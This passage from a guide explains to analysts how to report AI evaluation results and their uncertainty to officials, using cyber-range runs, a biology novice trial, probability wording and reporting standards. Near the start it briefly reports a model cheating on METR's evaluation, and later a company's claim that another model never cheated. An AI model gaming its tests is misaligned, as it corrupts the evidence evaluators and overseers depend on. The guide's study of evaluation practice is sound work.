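METR still reached a judgment about risk, using other evidence. It considered the long-term trend and further benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgment was not fully independent, because OpenAI had supplied some of the evidence and had the right to review and approve the post, although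 METR stated that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

An analyst could have told an official: "The usual measure failed because the model cheated. Based on other evidence, METR does not think the model can do AI research without people. The cheating is also a concern, and here is what the company is doing about it." An official who asks for the number should get all three numbers and the reason they differ.

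## Saying how sure the analysts are

Analysts have to explain where their doubt comes from as well as how large it is. METR, for example, had three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it counted the model's cheating in three ways, and a wider interval would not have told an official that. A small test can produce a high or low score by luck, even a large test can measure the wrong thing, and competent people can disagree about the same results. An official who hears only that "considerable uncertainty remains" can't tell whether to pay for more runs, ask for a different test, or have two analysts discuss why they disagree.

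| Why the analysts are unsure | What they could write | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The test was small | "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Its true rate on this test could be anywhere from 11% to 60%." | More runs |
| The test may not measure what matters | "The simulated network had no defenders. We don't know how the model would do against a company that has them." | A different test |
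| The analysts disagree | "Two of us put the yearly risk near 1% and one puts it near 5%, because she expects the filters to fail sooner." | Finding the assumption that divides them |

Statistical intervals usually cover only uncertainty due to chance, and even these intervals were rare until recently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests. To address uncertainty about what a score means, Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers write down and justify the assumptions behind their interpretation.

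### Ten runs on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10. A minister would naturally conclude that the success rate had doubled in a month.

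Ten runs are too few to show that. Analysts can see how uncertain the score is by calculating a 95% interval, using a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method on simulated results and found that even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods for small evaluations and also recommends Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail results.

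If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the Wilson limits, in a form equivalent to the one in *CogniLoad* (2025), are:

*limits = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )*

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10, the top of the fraction is 0.492 plus or minus 0.343 and the bottom is 1.384, which gives limits of 11% and 60%. With 6 in 10, the limits are 31% and 83%.

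A director may take the 95% Wilson interval to mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 11% and 60%. Strictly, a Bayesian interval has that meaning and a Wilson interval does not. But for an analyst who starts with no opinion about the rate, the Bayesian interval is almost the same, 11% to 61%, so correcting the director is probably a poor use of a short meeting.

The two intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't show the versions are equally good, so the analyst should compare them directly. A standard method for small samples estimates that the newer version is between 12 percentage points worse and 60 points better than the older one. If the versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time.

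AISI also tested both versions on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Assuming the earlier version also had ten attempts, luck would give the newer version a combined lead this large across the two ranges only about 3% of the time. An analyst can therefore tell the minister that the newer version is probably better, but not that it is twice as good.

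The three April successes show that the model can take over a network of this kind, which is a different claim and needs no interval. AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It declined to extend the claim to well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also noted that the early failure on Cooling Tower did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range.

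More runs would not remove these limits. The success rate also depends on the budget, which AISI capped at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI expected a larger budget to improve the results.

A useful summary for a minister could read: "The model took over a small simulated company network without human help in 3 of 10 attempts. We can't yet say how often it would succeed, and no one was defending the network. A newer version did better and is probably more capable."

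AISI similarly explains one of its own time horizon results in full. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and it states the token limit and the condition that the tasks resemble those in its test. It also shows how much its trend depends on any one model, using a check that officials can understand without knowing any statistics. Before Mythos, the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

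### No failures in 300 trials

Safeguard tests often find no successful attacks. If testers make 300 attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the textbook confidence interval is useless because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, it shrinks to zero width and suggests complete certainty.

The analyst can instead ask how bad the filter could be and still produce this result. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance of 300 clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%, so a filter that lets through 1 attempt in 100 would pass this test about one time in twenty. A worse filter would pass less often. This gives the rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics:

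*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials*

With no failures in 300 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Wilson's formula gives 1.3% because its 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit, while the rule of three leaves 5%. Both are correct, and an analyst should pick one before the test and keep to it. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the rule-of-three limit to about 1.6%.

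An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. OpenAI reported that Astra never cheated in its hacking tests, and readers of such a statement should first ask how many tests were run.

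The trials also have to be separate pieces of evidence. If the 300 attempts were 30 prompts repeated ten times each, and a prompt that fails once nearly always fails, the attempts provide only about as much evidence as 30 separate ones, and the limit is nearer 10%.

A clean record applies only to the kind of attempt that the testers made. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text that models write, gives an extreme example. One small model made no errors of a certain type in about 180 prompts, and the benchmark correctly reported an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate. When the prompts asked for the text in a different wrapping, the same model made that type of error 92% of the time. Formatting errors are harmless, but attackers look for changes that have this kind of effect. It is therefore sound to write "We found no failures in 300 attempts of these five types, so the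 failure rate for such attempts is probably below 1%", but not "The filter is more than 99% effective", because the second claim also covers attempts that nobody tested.

### A trial that found no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organization, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked on their own for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

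The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning luck could easily have produced it. An official may take this to mean that AI makes no difference.

The interval shows why that is wrong. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI cutting beginners' chance of success by three-quarters, or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

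The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Before it began, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and chose the number of participants to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Far fewer finished, and Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had really doubled the odds of success. Nearly two out of three such trials would have found "no significant difference" despite an effect that most officials would want to know about.

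Because so few people finished, the team later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. (The upper limit for the whole core sequence is also 2.62, by coincidence.) The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But it uses more of the data, and a larger share of the AI group got through on 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

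The upper limit may be the most useful number for an official, because it largely rules out the fear that mid-2025 models made beginners ten times as capable, at least for these tasks. The lower limit leaves open the possibility that AI had no effect or made them less capable.

A trial with this many results also lets people choose the one they like. Someone could reassure a minister by quoting 5.2% against 6.6%, or alarm her by quoting the significant difference on the cell-growing task among people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. Both comparisons are accurate, which is a good reason to agree on the main measure in advance, as this team did. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI goes further and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before its staff get access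 to a model.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* told general readers that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, but that the results suggested "a positive trend". Both statements are fair, but a reader with no statistics may not see how both can be true. It would be clearer to say, "The trial was too small to show whether AI helps beginners finish the whole process. AI probably helped a little with single tasks, and it is unlikely to have made beginners more than about two and a half times as likely to succeed at a typical task."

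### What the trial could not measure

Much of the argument since the trial has been about what it measured. One side took the result to mean that the real barrier is hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text. In that case, better models will change little. The other side thought the models were not good enough yet, in which case the result is already out of date.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used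 the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

The beginners' failures were therefore partly due to the models' advice, which was often wrong, and not only to their own lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This does not prove that beginners would do better with them, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. But an official who uses the 2026 paper to make a decision about a 2026 model is relying on a test of much weaker advice. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

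A researcher at METR (2026) who helped run the trial wrote that such caveats are hard to reconcile with policymakers' demands for clear yes-or-no answers. He still considered the result very informative, because it surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warned that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. People with a real motive might learn to use the models better than the participants, 40% of whom never uploaded a picture.

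### What "likely" means

Analysts often use words when a number feels too exact. In 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed giving each term a fixed range of probabilities.

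Several organizations now do this, but with different ranges. The table compares Kent's scale with the 2015 directive for American intelligence agencies, the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, and the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Term | Kent | United States | United Kingdom | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (Kent: "probably not") | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
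| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Very or highly likely | No such term | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: "virtually certain") | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% or more | 99–100% |

When a British analyst writes "likely", they mean a probability of at most 75%, while an IPCC author could mean 95%. If an AI company uses the word without giving a scale, readers from either background will assume the one they know.

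Readers can misjudge terms such as "very likely" even when a scale at the back of the report defines them. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from IPCC reports and state what probability each one conveyed. Readers consistently placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, giving "very likely" too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one. They did better when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

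David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, who study intelligence analysis, compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers and in both in *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021). Adding numbers to the words brought readers closer to the meaning the sender intended, but numbers alone did at least as well. An analyst can keep the word if the organization's style requires it, but should include the number too.

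The usual scales also work badly for rare disasters. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with a more capable AI, but both figures are a "remote chance" on the British scale. A minister who got only the words would not learn that the estimate had risen fivefold. For risks this small, "about 3 in 1,000 a year, rising to 15 in 1,000" is easier to compare than any verbal label.

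Intelligence analysts also state how confident they are, which is supposed to describe the quality of the evidence and not the likelihood of the event. An analyst can say with high confidence that a coin toss has a 50% chance of heads, but may have little evidence for saying that a foreign leader has a 50% chance of resigning. The American directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. This precaution probably isn't enough, since Irwin and Mandel later found that both intelligence analysts and ordinary readers mixed up the two. An analyst can avoid the jargon by saying what might change the estimate: "We put this at 30%. The results of next week's test could move it to 10% or to 60%."

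### The estimates before Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) uses published accounts to reconstruct the advice he received. One senior CIA analyst was about 95% sure that bin Laden was there, and others were about 80% sure. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put the probability at 60%, and some estimates were 40% or lower.

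Obama told his advisers that it was a coin flip, but he ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. That doesn't show that the person who said 95% had judged the evidence better than the person who said 60%. Obama later complained that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of more useful information.

His complaint was reasonable, but the advice was more informative than a coin flip. The plain average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is 69%. If he had no reason to trust one adviser over another, something near that was a better summary than 50%. People often treat disagreement as if it meant even odds, which here would have ignored the fact that most of the estimates were above 50%.

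An average still doesn't show why the advisers differed. According to Morell, they had all seen the same evidence, but those who had recently had successes against terrorists trusted it more than those who remembered the agency's mistake about Iraqi weapons. Four similar estimates would not have independently confirmed each other, because they would have relied on the same evidence and could all have been wrong for the same reason.

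Someone could have told Obama: "Our estimates run from about 40% to 95%, and a fair summary is about 70%. Nobody has evidence that the others lack. We differ over how far to trust a circumstantial case after Iraq. The disagreement doesn't affect your decision if you would go ahead at 40%, but it does if you would go ahead only at 80%. In that case, you should ask what we could learn by waiting and whether the delay might give us away."

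Analysts sometimes disagree simply because they have tested different versions of an AI model. In the spring of 2026, some thought that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and others thought that the two were about equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of them had been testing an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. On AISI's simulated company network, for example, the first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished 3 of 10 attempts. An average of the two opinions would not have described either version accurately. Analysts should average their opinions only after checking that they are all answering the same question about the same version of a model.

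For the later version, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the existing trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Most other groups report 95% intervals, which would be wider for the same estimates, so an official who compares intervals from two reports should check the percentage first.

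Disagreement can also shrink because people learn from new evidence or because they want to avoid standing out. Either could explain a result in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, where forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after people saw the novice trial's results and each other's forecasts. To tell the two apart, an analyst can collect everyone's estimate separately, show them the new evidence and collect the estimates again, and only then let them see each other's.

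### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many analysts fear that admitting how little they know will make an official stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with the public in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement in words that it might be higher or lower.

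Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Describing the uncertainty in words reduced trust more. The researchers did not establish why, but perhaps a vague warning leaves readers to imagine how large the error is. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty Around Statistics, on Public Trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also found that numerical ranges did little damage to trust.

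Admitting that the evidence is weak can lower people's trust in it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Claudia Schneider and colleagues gave people information about whether eye protection reduced infections. Those told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than those told nothing about its quality, who reacted much as if the evidence had been good. The lower trust was therefore appropriate. An analyst who keeps quiet about a weak test to protect her credibility leads readers to trust the result more than they should.

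The readers in these experiments were members of the public who had no decision to make. A chief executive who has paid for weeks of testing and wants to launch soon may be less patient with a range, but the experiments didn't test this. They also measured trust after a single reading, while an adviser may brief the same person for years. Over that time, she probably loses more trust by giving an exact figure that turns out wrong than by giving a range that turns out right, especially with officials who already distrust numbers because earlier ones were wrong.

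### Whether officials use the interval

Decision-makers can trust an interval and still give it too little weight. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, development staff and researchers what effect they expected from aid programs, showed them study results, and asked again. They found that participants paid too little attention to the width of the interval, which they call variance neglect. Participants also changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse.

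A hypothetical case shows how much the width should matter. A minister thinks that AI raises beginners' success in the laboratory by about 10 percentage points, and her estimate could easily be off by 5. A new study reports a rise of 30 points. If she treats both errors as following the usual bell curve, her new estimate should be:

*new estimate = old estimate + w × (study result − old estimate)*

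*w = (old error)² / [ (old error)² + (study's error)² ]*

If the study's typical error is also 5 points, *w* is one half and she should move to 20 points. If the typical error is 15 points, *w* is one-tenth and she should move to 12. Both studies would have the same headline, and with variance neglect she would move nearly as far for the weak study as for the strong one.

Like officials who want an aid program to work, people who want to launch an AI model hope for a particular result. If the same bias applies to them, a reassuring test with a wide interval would be especially likely to get more weight than it deserves. The comparison is imperfect, because officials who want an aid program to work may be more hopeful than those who are worried about an AI accident.

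Analysts can help decision-makers judge how much a result should change their views. After the novice trial, a briefing that gave only "1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62)" would have left each reader to work that out alone. The analyst could have added: "Before this trial we expected AI to help beginners a great deal. We now think the models of mid-2025 helped them a little, but the trial should change our view of this year's models much less."

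## Writing the report, with its summary page, tables and charts

A carefully worded caveat is useless if the reader never gets to it. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in January 2003, Boeing engineers had to judge whether a piece of foam that broke off at launch had damaged the left wing. Eight days into the flight, they showed their slides to NASA managers. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". In its first lines, the engineers explained that a computer model had overestimated the damage in past tests, which sounded reassuring. They gave the foam's volume only in the last lines, several levels of bullet points down. It was 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

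The foam that struck Columbia was 640 times as large as the test pieces, so the tests provided very little evidence about the strike. The engineers had noted this on their slide, but a manager who read only the title and the first few lines would have been reassured. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (Tufte, 2003) directs readers to page 191 of the accident report, which discusses the slide.

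It would be wrong to blame the slide for the deaths. The investigators considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", according to Spaceflight Now. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticized the silence of NASA's safety staff. Managers had turned down requests for photographs of the wing, and the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge, not in the tiles that the slide discussed. A better slide might have changed nothing, but the engineers could have given it a title that was hard to misread, such as "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested, so we don't know whether the wing is safe".

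### The order of the report

The report should open with the decision, the date it is due, the options and the analysts' recommendation, so that a chief executive who stops after the first page still knows what she has to decide. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked high-ranking US federal employees what kept them from using evidence. The most common answers were that they weren't sure how to turn it into action and found the recommendations hard to interpret. Analysts who aren't supposed to recommend a course of action, as is usually the case in intelligence work, can instead describe what they expect to happen under each option.

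The two or three results that support the recommendation come next. These can be the results that would have changed the recommendation if they had come out differently. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues rank a trial with novices as primary evidence, expert red-teaming as important, and a multiple-choice benchmark as only supporting. Without a ranking like this, a reader will probably give ten scores in a list equal weight. If an important result weighs against the recommendation, it also belongs on the first page.

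The analysts should then state what would change their conclusion. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, requires this. To comply fully, developers must also state whether they registered their criteria publicly or with a credible outsider before the tests. In the invented example, the developer had told the British and American government institutes about five conditions, any three of which would have raised the model's risk level. A director can also use such a list after the release to recognize news that should make her reopen the decision.

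The report next describes any dissent and the reasons for it. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a team in which three of eight people disagree with the conclusion. One is worried by what he saw during a trial, another wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming, and the third expects the model to cross a threshold within three months. Each objection calls for a different response, which readers couldn't tell from a report that said only that the team was not unanimous. STREAM also requires developers to report how long the team had to consider the results before release, since a unanimous opinion formed in two days deserves less trust than one formed in two weeks.

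The technical record comes last and is mainly for the decision-maker's own adviser, a regulator or an outside reviewer. These readers will want the exact model version, the safeguards that were on during the tests, sample questions, the number of runs and the elicitation methods. Each claim on the first page should include the page number of its evidence. Someone who ran the tests should check the finished first page, because it is easy to claim more in a summary than the record supports.

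Using the same order in every report would help people who read more than one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 others and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels.

### What the reporting standards require

Most current standards serve specialists. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups and comes with a three-page template. It requires all the information to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may leave out dangerous details if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. But STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and satisfy every criterion.

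*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for telling readers more about the people behind a test. It covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also calls for an executive summary for non-technical readers.

Both standards depend on someone filling in a form, which developers have often failed to do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built a website that automatically collects published results, about 102,000 of them from 5,816 models. It flags whether outsiders could rerun a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score and whether it can fairly be compared with others. The default view turns technical gaps into plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."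 (*EvalCards*, from 2025, is a separate proposal with almost the same name.)

*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a companion guide from the EvalEval Coalition, suggests sentences that an official can safely repeat. She can report what share of a model's results comes from independent evaluators, or that the collection contains no safety results for that model. She can't conclude from the website that a model is the safest or that it complies with a law. The guide also warns against reading a missing value as a low score.

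*What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from the AAIMES Network, an international group of evaluators whose members include the EU AI Office's safety unit and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. It proposes a shorter minimum set of information and deals most fully with secrecy. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive information, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

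| Standard | What it covers | Whom it helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological benchmarks, from the threat they relate to through to how the developer interpreted the results | Outside experts checking a developer's reasoning | Whether the test was any good |
| Audit Cards (2025) | The testers, their methods, access, pay and reviewers | Anyone deciding how far to trust a tester | Whether the testers did the work well |
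| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | Gaps in the public record of a score | Officials and journalists looking up a published result | Unpublished results, and whether the model is safe |
| AAIMES note (undated) | Purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Evaluators deciding what to share with whom | How to score a report against it |

An analyst writing for a board can use both STREAM and Audit Cards. STREAM's last group of criteria, on interpreting results, fits the first page well, and so do the Audit Cards questions about money and access. Most of the other items belong in the technical record.

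### Reports that don't support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized their reports in a 2025 post, *AI Companies' Eval Reports Mostly Don't Support Their Claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that a model had done well on tests of dangerous abilities, then concluded that it was not too dangerous without explaining why. The companies may have had good reasons, but a reader could not check them.

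*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 of STREAM's criteria. At least one report fully met 8 of the criteria, at least one partly met another 8, and no report met the other 7. No single test was documented nearly that well. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three developers specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

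Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation. But anyone who relied on that report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

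The three reports predate STREAM, so Reed and colleagues measured how well developers reported before the standard existed, not whether they comply now. All three assessors helped to write the standard. But they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most others were probably worse.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 earlier reports, published from 2023 to early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Scores were lowest for information about the testers' access to the model (0.35) and how the company chose and paid the testers (0.15), the details a suspicious official most needs.

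The figures from Evaluation Cards look even worse, but some need careful interpretation. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Documentation for the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, partly because of gaps in their sources, where only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card. More worrying for officials, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in about half of these their scores differed by more than the site's 5% limit.

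Independent testers may not be free to report what they find. Stelling and colleagues also scored the 12 companies' frameworks on how far they commit each company to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest, at 77%, and some companies scored zero. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A director who reads an outside evaluator's findings should therefore ask whether the company had the right to change or block them.

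### Tables

Toma and Bell's experiment gives good evidence for showing options side by side. In 2021, 191 federal employees from 22 agencies read about hypothetical government programs and stated the most they would pay for each. The researchers randomly varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved a final goal, such as better health, or only an intermediate one. When a program's total impact doubled, officials valued it only 33% more (90% interval: 21% to 45%), according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*.

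Officials responded much more strongly to a program's impact when they saw two similar programs on the same screen. Doubling the impact then raised their valuation by 59%. It raised their valuation by 53% in another version, where a calculator converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped, which the officials could have worked out themselves.

Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, who started at 21%. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reported that side-by-side comparison added 25 percentage points and the calculator 17. Using both roughly doubled the gain.

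The programs were hypothetical, and only 13% of the officials contacted took part. Officials also shouldn't necessarily pay twice as much for twice the impact, since they may have other reasons to want a program. But those reasons can't be the full explanation, because giving officials a calculator changed their answers. An AI company can apply both ideas by putting the release options in adjacent rows and giving the expected number of attacks a year for each. This conversion is much less reliable than the one in the experiment, because Toma and Bell only had to divide the cost by the number of people and years, while an AI analyst needs a risk model that relies on many guesses.

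A side-by-side table also needs scores from the same test. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI put the new model's results next to the previous model's and warned readers not to compare these results directly with those in older system cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. A warning like this belongs next to the table, since readers will otherwise compare its scores with older ones.

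Medical researchers have tested tables that compare outcomes with and without a treatment. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch randomly gave Americans either ordinary drug advertisements or advertisements with a one-page table showing the share of people who experienced each benefit and side effect with and without the drug. In one trial, which used advertisements for two heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the table chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without it. In a second trial, 72% of people with the table correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the table overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more.

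GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, adds a column to the results table that shows how certain the reviewers are about each result, from "high" to "very low". Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman tested such tables in *Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding* (2010). In one small trial, 93% of readers with the table correctly answered a question about the main results, compared with 44% of those who had the same review without it. On another question, the figures were 87% and 11%. Readers with the table found the key information in an average of 90 seconds, while the others took four minutes. The participants were attending a meeting of the organization that publishes these reviews, so they already knew how to read them.

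Both kinds of table rely on trials that count what happened to people with and without treatment. AI analysts rarely have such counts, but they can still copy the layout, with one row for each outcome or option and a column that rates certainty and gives the reason. A reason such as "low, because nobody has tested the customer checks" helps a director see what she could pay to find out.

### Charts

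An icon array suits a report that shows only one or two probabilities. It is a grid of small figures in which, for example, 3 out of 100 are colored. *The Impact of the Format of Graphical Presentation on Health-Related Knowledge and Treatment Choices* (Hawley et al., 2008) compared icon arrays with five other formats, using 2,412 people who read about medical treatments. Tables were best for remembering exact numbers but worse for grasping the overall picture. Icon arrays worked adequately for both, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. For the AI Security Institute's simulated network, an analyst could draw one square for each of the ten attempts and fill in three, which would also show how few attempts there were.

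If the quantity could take many values, an analyst can use a quantile dotplot. Each dot stands for an equally likely outcome, so each dot in a 20-dot plot represents a 5% chance. A director who would accept up to ten successful attacks a year can count the dots above ten. If there are three, the forecast gives a 15% chance of exceeding her limit.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested quantile dotplots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned more money for better choices. Those who saw a 50-dot plot earned 97% of the best possible amount, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted arrival time, and their choices were more consistent. But participants made many similar choices, and a chief executive may see such a plot only twice a year. An analyst should therefore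 explain each time what one dot means.

Error bars are more familiar and more likely to mislead. In a hypothetical trial, 400 people with an AI model score an average of 64 on a laboratory task and 400 people without it average 60. Individual scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The usual chart puts error bars around each average to show its 95% confidence interval, only 1.5 points either way. The bars don't overlap, so the effect looks large and certain. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the person with AI does better only about 57% of the time.

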